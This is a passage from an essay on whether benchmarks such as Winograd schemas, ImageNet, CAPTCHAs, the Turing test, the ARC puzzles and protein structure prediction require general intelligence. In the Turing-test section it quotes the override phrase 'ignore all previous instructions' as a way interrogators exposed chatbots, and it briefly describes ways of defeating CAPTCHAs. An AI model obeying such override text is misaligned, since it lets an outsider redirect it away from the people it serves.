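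The other reading is that learning to predict enormous amounts of text had given the models some of the common sense the test was meant to measure, just as it gave them the background knowledge that translators need. On this view, Levesque was wrong to treat statistics and knowledge as alternatives, because a good enough statistical model of what people write must capture much of what they know.

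Kocijan and colleagues suggested a way to tell the two readings apart, though they did not present it as one. A model that knows large things don't fit into small containers should be able to use that fact to pack a container, follow a story about packing or program a robot to pack, as well as to resolve pronouns. If it can use the fact only for pronouns, it has learned a trick. In 2022 they saw little sign that models had learned more than that. Language models have since become able to explain such facts, plan with them and write programs that depend on them, so the second reading now looks much more plausible.

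Either way, interpreting these pronouns did not require general intelligence. RoBERTa reached human level at it in 2019 and could not hold a conversation.

### Hard questions and easy ones since 2025

WinoGrande is no longer very informative about the best models. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, lower than the specially trained model of 2021, even though GPT-4 was far more capable in almost every other way. The last few points seem to depend on familiarity with the quirks of the test sentences.

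Progress on expert questions has been faster than on common sense. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with unlimited web access and more than half an hour per question. GPT-4 got 39%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94% on the hardest part of the set. It also scored 44% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 specialist questions that excluded any the leading models of 2024 could answer. The best models had scored below 10% when the exam appeared a year earlier.

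Some much easier questions have stayed hard for models for a surprisingly long time. SimpleBench, released in 2024, consists of everyday puzzles with misleading details. In one, someone puts a few ice cubes into a frying pan each minute while an egg fries, and the question is how many whole cubes are in the pan after three minutes. The answer is zero because the ice melts, so the numbers given are irrelevant. Nine people averaged 84% on the benchmark. The best model scored 42% when the benchmark was released, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 76% in late 2025.

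Models make similar mistakes on altered riddles. In one riddle, a boy's father has just died, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "he's my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024 several leading models gave the same answer to an altered version that stated outright that the surgeon was the boy's father. The nurses with the men's world record, in the 2026 translation benchmark, are another example. The models have learned the relevant facts but sometimes fail to use them when nothing in the wording points to them and a more familiar answer is available.

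A different problem is that models guess at short questions about obscure facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on a set of such questions, without web search. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer the other 1%. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. Most benchmarks would rank o4-mini higher, because they score a wrong answer the same as no answer. If a right answer earned a point and a wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 on a hundred questions and the newer model −4.

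## Image recognition and image understanding

In July 1966, Seymour Papert of MIT gave a group of summer workers the job of making a computer see. His plan, *The Summer Vision Project* (1966), was for their programs to divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe each region, and then name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. The group would start in July with balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, and move on in August to cigarette packs and batteries, then tools and cups.

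"The Summer Vision Project", Seymour Papert's 1966 memo, proposed building "a significant part of a visual system" in one summer, though people often retell it, unfairly, as a plan to solve all of vision. Its goals for August included naming objects such as cups. Twenty-five years later, the Jargon File's entry for *AI-complete* gave "The Vision Problem" as its first example.

Papert and the Jargon File were partly describing different tasks. Papert's final goal was to name objects, and a program can name a bathroom scale without understanding why someone might dread standing on it. Shapiro also called vision AI-complete, but only on a broad reading of what it means to interpret an image.

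### How networks learned to name objects

Papert's programmers had to decide in advance which properties of a shape mattered. A cylinder, for instance, had one smooth convex face and another bounded by two parallel lines and two curves. Nobody could write a description like that for a dog, which may be curled up or half hidden behind a sofa.

A convolutional neural network learns which properties matter from labelled examples. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image. At each position it computes

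*y* = max(0, *b* + Σ *w*ₖ*x*ₖ),

where the *x*ₖ are the brightnesses of the pixels under the filter, the *w*ₖ are the weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose *b* is 0 and the filter is a three-by-three grid whose rows all read −1, 0, 1. Over an evenly lit patch of wall the terms cancel and *y* is 0. If the left and middle columns are dark (0) and the right column is bright (1), *y* is 3. The filter therefore detects vertical edges where dark gives way to bright, and the same nine weights find such an edge anywhere in the picture.

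The next layer applies its own filters to the results, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Later layers respond to larger patterns, such as eyes or wheels. Between some layers the network keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so a pattern's exact position matters less. The last layers turn the results into a probability for each category. During training, the computer compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts every weight slightly to make that label more probable. This training produces the edge detectors without anyone designing them.

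The method proved effective in a yearly competition based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the internet. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then used them to label 100,000 new ones. A program could make five guesses per photograph and was counted right if any matched the label. In 2012 a network by three researchers in Toronto had an error rate of 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data, while the next best team's was 26.2%. The network, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had five convolutional layers and 60 million adjustable numbers. In their history of the competition, Russakovsky and colleagues (2014) report that almost every team used such networks by 2014, when Google's winning entry, GoogLeNet, had an error rate of 6.7%.

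### One patient human

The usual figure for human error on ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. As he describes in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014), he first tried to recruit others, but even his labmates kept overlooking categories and got 13% to 15% wrong. So he practised on 500 images and labelled 1,500 test images himself, at about one a minute. GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same images wrong. A second volunteer, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% of a smaller sample wrong.

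By February 2015 several networks had beaten the 5.1% error rate. Karpathy responded that human accuracy depends on how much effort people put in, and guessed that a group of very dedicated labellers might get down to 3%.

The kinds of mistake are more informative than the totals. Karpathy made 76. In 28 of them he confused similar animals, which is easy to do when the categories include more than 120 breeds of dog, and in another 18 he hadn't realised that the right category was on the list. About three fifths of his errors therefore came from gaps in specialist knowledge or in his memory of the list, so a network could pass the human baseline by being very good at telling dog breeds apart. GoogLeNet more often missed small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, and had trouble with colour-filtered photographs. It also failed on drawings, plush toys and shadows, which Karpathy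 recognised without trouble.

The networks were also less reliable than their scores suggested. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports an attempt to collect new test images by the original procedure. The networks did worse on the new images, probably because small differences in how people had selected them made them harder. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that people do about equally well on both sets. When Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had people relabel the original test images more carefully for *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), the latest improvements shrank substantially, because some of the apparent progress had come from learning the quirks of the old labels.

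Even so, naming objects does not take general intelligence. GoogLeNet could only label pictures, yet its error rate was within two percentage points of a trained human's.

### The president and the bathroom scale

Karpathy had already explained why naming objects would not be enough in *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012), a short, gloomy essay about a funny photograph. According to Eversberg's *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (2024), Marvin Nicholson, President Obama's trip director, was weighing himself in a locker room at the University of Texas on 9 August 2010 when Obama, behind him, jokingly put a toe on the scale.

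Karpathy listed what a viewer has to work out to see the joke. Some of the people in the picture are only reflections in mirrors. The scale is a few white pixels against a pale background, and the viewer identifies it mostly from the way Nicholson is standing. Obama's foot is pressing on the scale, which raises the reading, but Nicholson can't see the foot and probably can't feel it. In a few seconds the number will puzzle him, and people are sensitive about their weight. The onlookers are laughing because they can see this coming, so the viewer has to reason about people who are reasoning about someone else. The scene is funnier because presidents don't usually do this sort of thing.

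The list makes Shapiro's vague "interpretation" much more precise, because one could ask a machine about each item. It also shows that people can understand a picture without getting everything right, since Karpathy mistook the locker room for a hallway but still understood the joke.

He saw no way to build a program that could make these inferences, or even to collect the data it would learn from, such as information about how a scale works. He wrote that "we are very, very far and this depresses me." He doubted that more images, more text and better training would be enough, and thought a machine might need a body and years of experience of the world.

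As with translation, the data already existed, in what people have written about scales, vanity and practical jokes. A general model that takes images usually cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers of the kind it uses for words, so it can apply what it has learned from text to the picture. In March 2023 Karpathy, by then working at OpenAI, said that GPT-4 had explained the photograph correctly. He added that his essay might have been in its training data, a risk that makes any famous picture an unreliable test.

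Newer questions avoid that problem, and the best models answer most of them correctly. The *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) from Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, consists of questions whose answers are not written in the image. One shows a car crash and asks which side of the white car's front end was hit, from the driver's point of view. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon got 94.0% right and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol got 93.6%. Models also do well on images from professional work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right button or menu in a screenshot of specialist software. OpenAI's previous model got 76.9%.

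These tests cover Karpathy's spatial and physical items better than his social ones. But a model that can discuss embarrassment and pranks in text has most of what is required for the social items, and nothing suggests that a body is necessary. If explaining such a scene requires general intelligence, some general-purpose models now have it.

### Ropes, blocks and tangled lines

Models have done surprisingly badly at basic visual tasks. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 puzzles that depend as little as possible on language or knowledge, many of them based on material for young children. Adults averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, scored 49.7%, and in a pilot study it was about 20 points behind six-year-olds. The same model had scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures. One of the worst results, highlighted in The Decoder's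 *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, was in counting the blocks in a three-dimensional stack, where no model scored above 20.5% and people scored 100%.

The university questions never measured vision alone. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that a model could score 42.9% on MMMU without being shown the images. In their own puzzles, models often failed to follow a line past the point where it crossed another, or to work out how a solid object would look from another side. They also asked image generators to draw their answers on the picture, which helped with some of the tasks, though not reliably.

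Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *An Exam for Active Observers*, which is that people keep moving their eyes, checking a guess and looking again, while a model typically encodes the picture once and reasons from that. In principle the model can still shift its attention from patch to patch as it reasons, so they built a test of whether it does. The pictures contain details that no short description can preserve. Twenty scattered dots, for example, have 190 pairwise distances. One task is to follow a tangled rope from end to end, and another is to count the patches of cloth that match a template.

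In July 2026 the results on 85 such items were:

| Who or what took the test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Three people, on average | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% |
| Three coding agents, which could write and run their own image-processing programs | 24.7% to 50.6% |

Letting the models reason for longer barely helped. The agents did better, but their programs often made errors on realistic pictures. The agents did not detect these errors, because that would have required examining the picture carefully.

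The test has only 85 items, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since. Models also improve on visual benchmarks that they initially fail. *ZeroBench* included only questions that every leading model failed, so the first scores were 0% by design. A year later, the best models could answer 19% of the questions at least once in five tries, but only 6% in all five.

The models of mid-2026 had not solved vision by the Jargon File's standard, which is a system that sees as well as a human. Yet their failures fit poorly with the original argument that vision is AI-complete because it takes so much context and "intelligence". Models now have the context, but they could not follow a rope, which requires almost no knowledge of the world and seems to be the part of vision that needs general intelligence least.

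### The bet behind CAPTCHAs

For two decades, websites used a related idea, the CAPTCHA ("completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart"), a puzzle that a visitor must solve to open an account or post a comment. Von Ahn and colleagues, who had defined hard AI problems for this purpose, saw a benefit in either outcome. The puzzle would keep automated programs out unless someone wrote a program that beat it, which would mean that a hard AI problem had been solved.

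The first widely used puzzles were distorted words. Programs could soon read the simpler ones, so designers ran the letters together and drew lines through them, which made them harder for people too. By the mid-2010s, neural networks trained on distorted text could read even the difficult versions. Many sites switched to photographs and asked visitors to click on every square with a traffic light or a bus. But finding a bus in a photograph is close to what the ImageNet networks did, and recognisers trained on street scenes could soon do it too. Sites came to rely more on visitors' behaviour, such as how they moved the mouse, and showed puzzles mainly to those who looked suspicious.

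So the designers won their bet in a modest sense, since programs acquired the useful abilities of reading messy text and spotting objects. But each task required only a narrow system. A program that read warped letters was no help in recognizing buses, and neither ability brought anyone closer to a machine that could understand the joke about the scale.

Attackers could also beat the puzzle without solving any AI problem, in which case the bet was lost. Yampolskiy describes services that paid workers in poor countries to solve CAPTCHAs, and others that offered visitors pornography for solving them. An attacker also doesn't need a high success rate. If nobody limits the number of tries, a program that solves one puzzle in ten can open a thousand accounts in about ten thousand attempts.

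Zhang and colleagues devised tangled-rope puzzles that have some advantages over CAPTCHAs based on pictures of traffic lights. A computer can produce any number of them with known answers, and people solve nearly all of them. GPT-5.5 working alone solved only about one in ten, but the best coding agent solved half, which is too often for the puzzles to reliably keep bots out.

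## The Turing test and the ARC puzzles

A CAPTCHA tests one small skill, but Turing and François Chollet, the AI researcher who published the ARC puzzles in 2019, both wanted to test general intelligence. Their two tests should require it if any tests do.

### Turing's forecast

Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to discuss, so in 1950 he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, then has to say which is which. The person tries to help the interrogator, and the machine tries to mislead them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Turing's forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. A machine meets that forecast if it fools the interrogator in at least 30% of games, though a machine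 indistinguishable from a person would do so in half.

At the end of the twentieth century, judges could still identify the programs entered for the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on the Turing test, by asking simple questions. A program called PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, and Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of its judges in 2014, but these trials were too small to show how either would do against an average interrogator.

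*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a much larger trial, with 126 students in San Diego and 158 people hired online. In each game, the interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes. The machines were three large language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. The median game was eight messages long.

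Some of the models got only brief instructions and some background information. Others were also told to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, usually answers in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't pretend to know much. Over 1,023 games the results were:

| Machine | Persona | Interrogator chose the machine | Interrogator chose the person |
|---|---|---|---|
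| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | 79% |

Turing's forecast therefore came true about 25 years late, and the machines had thousands of times the memory he expected them to need. GPT-4.5 and Llama exceeded his 30% threshold even without the persona.

The interrogators mostly didn't use the game to test intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reason they gave most often for their choices was a contestant's writing style. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Ignorance was a fairly reliable sign of a human, and the persona imitated it. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate while making the model show less of its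 ability.

Jones and Bergen concluded that the game measures how humanlike a machine seems. They also argued that superficial tricks can't fully explain the wins, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person. That argument is weak if interrogators judge by style, since a model that types casually can then seem more human than a person who writes in full sentences. Jones and Bergen point out that a longer game with expert interrogators would be a harder test. A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, due to be settled by 2029, requires two-hour interviews.

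### Block's table

Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass the Turing test by looking up its replies in a stored table. He argued that the intelligence in those replies would belong to the people who wrote them. If he is right, good conversation cannot prove that a machine is intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how the machine produces its answers.

The models of 2025 cannot have worked by looking up stored replies. If an interrogator had only ten billion sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, surely an underestimate, there would be 10⁴⁰ possible conversations after four remarks, each needing its own stored reply. Llama 3.1 has only 405 billion numbers, or about 4 × 10¹¹, so it must compose replies to conversations that nobody stored. It could still do so unintelligently, but Block's counterexample gives no reason to think it does.

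### Intelligence as efficiency

ARC-AGI-2, a new set of coloured-grid puzzles, appeared in March 2025, the same month Jones and Bergen released their results. According to the software company IntuitionLabs, untrained people could solve the puzzles, but no AI system scored above 5% at first. GPT-4.5 could therefore pass for a person and still fail badly at a simple kind of reasoning.

Chollet had explained the idea behind such puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy nearly any amount of skill with built-in knowledge or practice. AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself to learn chess, many more than a person could play in a lifetime. Chollet defined intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula is the average, over a range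 of tasks, of

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has encountered before, the priors are the knowledge its makers built in, and the experience is its practice. A system that reaches the same skill as another with a tenth as much knowledge and practice scores ten times as high. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as a practical substitute.

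Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. In this invented one, 0 is an empty cell and the other digits are colours:

```
Example 1         Example 2         Test
0 3 0   0 0 0     2 0 0   0 0 0     6 0 1   ? ? ?
0 0 0 → 0 0 0     0 0 4 → 2 0 0     6 0 0 → ? ? ?
5 0 0   5 3 0     7 0 0   7 0 4     0 8 0   ? ? ?
```

After the first example, the rule could be "move everything to the bottom row" or "let everything fall". The second example rules out the first rule, because the 2 lands on top of the 7. In the test grid, the two 6s drop by one cell and the 1 drops by two, which gives the rows 0 0 0, 6 0 0 and 6 8 1. Solving the puzzle requires no language or factual knowledge, only a basic idea of how objects behave. Chollet restricted ARC to this kind of basic knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

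### Three ways to solve a grid

The first successful programs used program search. The programmer supplies a list of operations, such as rotating the grid or letting cells fall, and the computer tries combinations until one turns every example input into its output. With 100 operations, there are 100 million possible four-step sequences. A program of this type won the first public contest in 2020 by solving about 20% of the puzzles.

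Another method trains a neural network during the test, on the examples in the puzzles it has to solve. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a tiny network that is clearly a narrow system, since it learned only from ARC puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on a single graphics card.

The third method is to give the puzzles to a general language model. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, although language models had improved enormously at almost everything else. Developers then trained models to reason at length before answering. On 20 December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, announced a "breakthrough high score" by one of these models, OpenAI's o3. It solved 75.7% of the puzzles at roughly $20 each, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

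People do less well on these puzzles than the phrase "easy for humans" suggests. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a study in which 316 people tried the 400 public test puzzles and got about 64% right on average.

Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier language model had, but said it did not have general intelligence because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He proposed instead that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

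### The second version

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of the first version but used puzzles that resist brute-force search. Progress on it was slightly slower than the first scores after o3 might have suggested. The winner of the foundation's 2025 contest, which strictly limits computing, scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle. That December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54%. The foundation still stated on its home page that new ideas were needed, but it named 2025 the year of the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it.

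By July 2026 GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the contest five months later with 91.25%, using a system that runs offline. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 36% on the contest's public leaderboard. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used pure program search, with no neural network, to solve 13% of the public puzzles for $0.000035 each.

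### Games without rules

The foundation had already started on a third version. The first two gave the solver all the relevant information at once, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the third would also test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal.

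A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline. To set the baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level, leaving out those who gave up. It hoped that counting actions would allow the first comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn, which is what Chollet's definition calls for. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI systems scored below 1% in March and that people can solve all the games, though this doesn't mean that every player solved every game.

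In late July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In that setup Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, enough to pay people at the foundation's rates for more than a thousand games.

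The higher figure seems fairer to compare with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder, would allow general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but not software written specially to beat the benchmark. Such software can raise scores greatly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports a score of 99% on the public games with two Claude models. The software had the models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan.

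### What a pass was worth

If each version of ARC detected general intelligence, a model that did well on one should do well on the others. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these scores from the second half of 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
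| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solves nearly all of the first set and almost none of the third. Part of the gap in the last column comes from the setup, since the scores near 100% used the setup that preserves reasoning. But even in the standard setup, Fable 5.2 scored 81% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70%. A high score on the first two versions therefore showed that a model could infer rules from examples, but not that it could work out how to play an unfamiliar game.

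The first two versions of ARC did not clearly require general intelligence either. Vakde's network, which handles only grids, solved 44% of the first set, more than GPT-4o. It solved only 7% of the second, which suggests that the redesign worked for a while, but a year later small specialised systems were doing much better on that set too. No comparable narrow system has matched the best general models on ARC-AGI-3.

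A low score could also be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for decades, and then scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ordinary people can finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the model losing its earlier reasoning between moves, which means the benchmark was partly measuring a memory setting.

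Under Chollet's definition, judging a system's intelligence from its score requires knowing how much knowledge and practice went into it, but the leaderboards record only the score and the cost. The test puzzles are secret, but their format is public, so a company can generate any number of similar puzzles for training. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a model takes inside a game, not what it learned beforehand. A fair comparison with people would also have to count their years of experience.

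ARC was still a better test than Turing's game in one respect. Its low scores between 2020 and 2024 exposed a real weakness in language models while most benchmarks showed rapid progress, and the first big jump came with a substantial change in how the models worked. Designing the puzzles to require general intelligence made low scores more informative, but it did much less to make high scores informative, because designers can only block shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

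The foundation had warned from the start that a top score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove general intelligence, and it repeated this when Astra got one. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* said that the games make the same demands on agents as real-world tasks. By September the foundation stressed that the games have fixed rules and clear goals and lack the complexity of the real world. Both statements are defensible, because the games require exploration and planning, but only on a small scale.

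ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether a system can invent new ideas. If most people find that hard too, the benchmark will no longer fit the criterion Chollet proposed in 2024, which was about tasks that ordinary people find easy.

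## Protein structure prediction

People can do most of the tasks discussed so far unaided, but nobody can look at a protein's chemical formula and see what shape it will take. Researchers spent about fifty years trying to make computers predict these shapes, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a narrow system, largely succeeded in 2020.

Nobody seems to have called protein structure prediction AI-complete. Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain* describes its reputation as "one of the truly difficult problems in computational biology", which is at most a claim about how long it would take to solve. AlphaFold 2 therefore didn't refute a claim that the task required general intelligence, the way Deep Blue refuted Hofstadter's claim about chess. It is better evidence of how much a narrow system can contribute to science.

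### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the order of the amino acids is now cheap, because DNA encodes it, but finding the shape is not. John Kendrew and Max Perutz set out to build the first three-dimensional model of a protein in the early 1950s, as McDonough (2024) recounts in *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?* Seventy years later, a single structure could still take months or years of laboratory work. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, put the number of proteins with known structures at about 100,000, out of billions of known sequences.

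A computer can't predict a protein's shape by trying every possible one. KDnuggets' *DeepMind’s AlphaFold & the Protein Folding Problem* (2021) explains Cyrus Levinthal's argument that a random search would take longer than the age of the universe, even for a chain of 100 amino acids. If each of the 99 links could take only three positions, the chain would have about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and a computer that tested a trillion a second would need more than 10²⁷ years.

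Proteins usually fold within seconds, because physical forces pull them into shape. Some researchers tried to simulate those forces, but this took too much computing even for medium-sized proteins, and their models of the physics weren't accurate enough. Others used the known structure of a related protein as a template, which worked well only when the two proteins were closely related.

### A blind contest

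In the early 1990s, researchers usually tested their methods on structures that were already public, so they could easily drift towards the known answer without meaning to. John Moult and others founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) to prevent this. Every two years since 1994, the organisers have asked laboratories for structures that are not yet public and released only the sequences. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results.

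The main score is the global distance test (GDT). *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈)/4,

where *P*ₙ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within *n* ångströms (Å) of their true position. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If half the amino acids are within 1 Å, 70% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 77.5. A score of about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment.

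For much of CASP's history, methods with human input did better than fully automatic ones, according to its organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2026). DeepMind entered in 2018 with the first AlphaFold, which predicted the distances between amino acids using a convolutional network, the type already used to label photographs. A separate step then searched for a shape that fitted those distances. *Before and after AlphaFold2* reports that AlphaFold won the harder categories by 68.3 points to 48.2. The team replaced this design completely for 2020.

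### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related sequences, mostly from other species, and lining them up. The aligned sequences contain indirect evidence about which amino acids touch. Suppose the 12th and the 85th touch and have opposite electric charges. If a mutation reverses the charge on the 12th, the two repel each other and the protein may stop working, unless the 85th changes too. The two positions therefore tend to change together in the relatives that survived. The evidence is messy, because two amino acids that never touch can also change together if both touch a third.

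The main part of the network, called the Evoformer, works on two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, so for a protein of 300 amino acids it has 90,000 entries. In each of 48 successive blocks, the network uses the first table to update the second, and uses the second to set how strongly positions in the first influence one another.

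It also makes the pairs consistent with one another. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A can't be more than 11 Å from C. The network learns this rule rather than being programmed with it. Its designers made such rules easy to learn by having it update the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, with each of the other amino acids used in turn as B.

The next part of the network converts the tables into a structure. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid body with a position and an orientation, starts with all of them at the same point, and then moves and turns each one. It may break the chain along the way, which lets it correct one part without dragging the rest along. The result goes back through the whole network three more times. Jumper and colleagues extracted the intermediate shapes and found that some proteins settled almost at once, while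 a difficult one from the COVID-19 virus kept changing until nearly the end. A real protein doesn't pass through these stages of the calculation as it folds.

AlphaFold 2 also estimates the accuracy of its prediction at each position, on a scale from 0 to 100. For 10,795 protein chains in a later test set, these estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy. A biologist can therefore see which parts of a prediction to rely on.

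During training, the computer lined up each predicted structure with the experimental one at a single amino acid, measured how far off all the atoms were, and repeated this for every other amino acid. It then adjusted the network to reduce these errors. The team also had a trained version predict structures for about 350,000 sequences and added its most confident predictions to the training data, which made the final version considerably more accurate. Training took about eleven days.

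### The results in 2020

AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a large margin. The first two rows below come from Jumper and colleagues, and the total score comes from *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, backbone of the chain | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Total score in the contest | 244.0 | 92.1 |

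The errors exclude the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, but AlphaFold 2 still typically placed the backbone to within the width of an atom. It did nearly as well outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 newer structures that had no close relative in its training data.

Moult said that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem, and two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Other groups caught up quickly once they knew it could be done. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* reported that a new academic system built on related ideas approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

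### What it left unsolved

AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a single protein's final shape, but it does not explain how the chain folds into that shape. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) adds that such tools can't simulate how proteins change over time or model them inside cells.

The 2024 contest measured several of the gaps. By then DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call it a modest improvement. Predictions for single proteins had stopped getting closer to experiment, probably because the experiments themselves are no more accurate than that. Other problems had a lot of room left:

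- Groups of proteins that work together. Predictions were good on average, but poor for three of eight complexes in which an antibody, or a smaller relative of one, grips its target. The two partners haven't evolved together, so their sequences contain no record of matching changes.
- RNA. The new methods were no better than the old ones, and both did very badly without a similar known structure to copy.
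- Drug-like molecules. AlphaFold 3 placed about half of them within roughly 1 Å, which may be accurate enough for a chemist deciding what to make next.
- Binding strength. Predicted rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.42, meaning they put about 71% of pairs of molecules in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. Giving the teams the true structures did not help.
- Proteins with several shapes. Of ten targets, only one yielded an accurate structure for a shape nobody had seen before.

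The result on binding strength is the most discouraging for drug development, because it means that even a perfect structure would leave one of the most useful questions unanswered.

### Successors and general models

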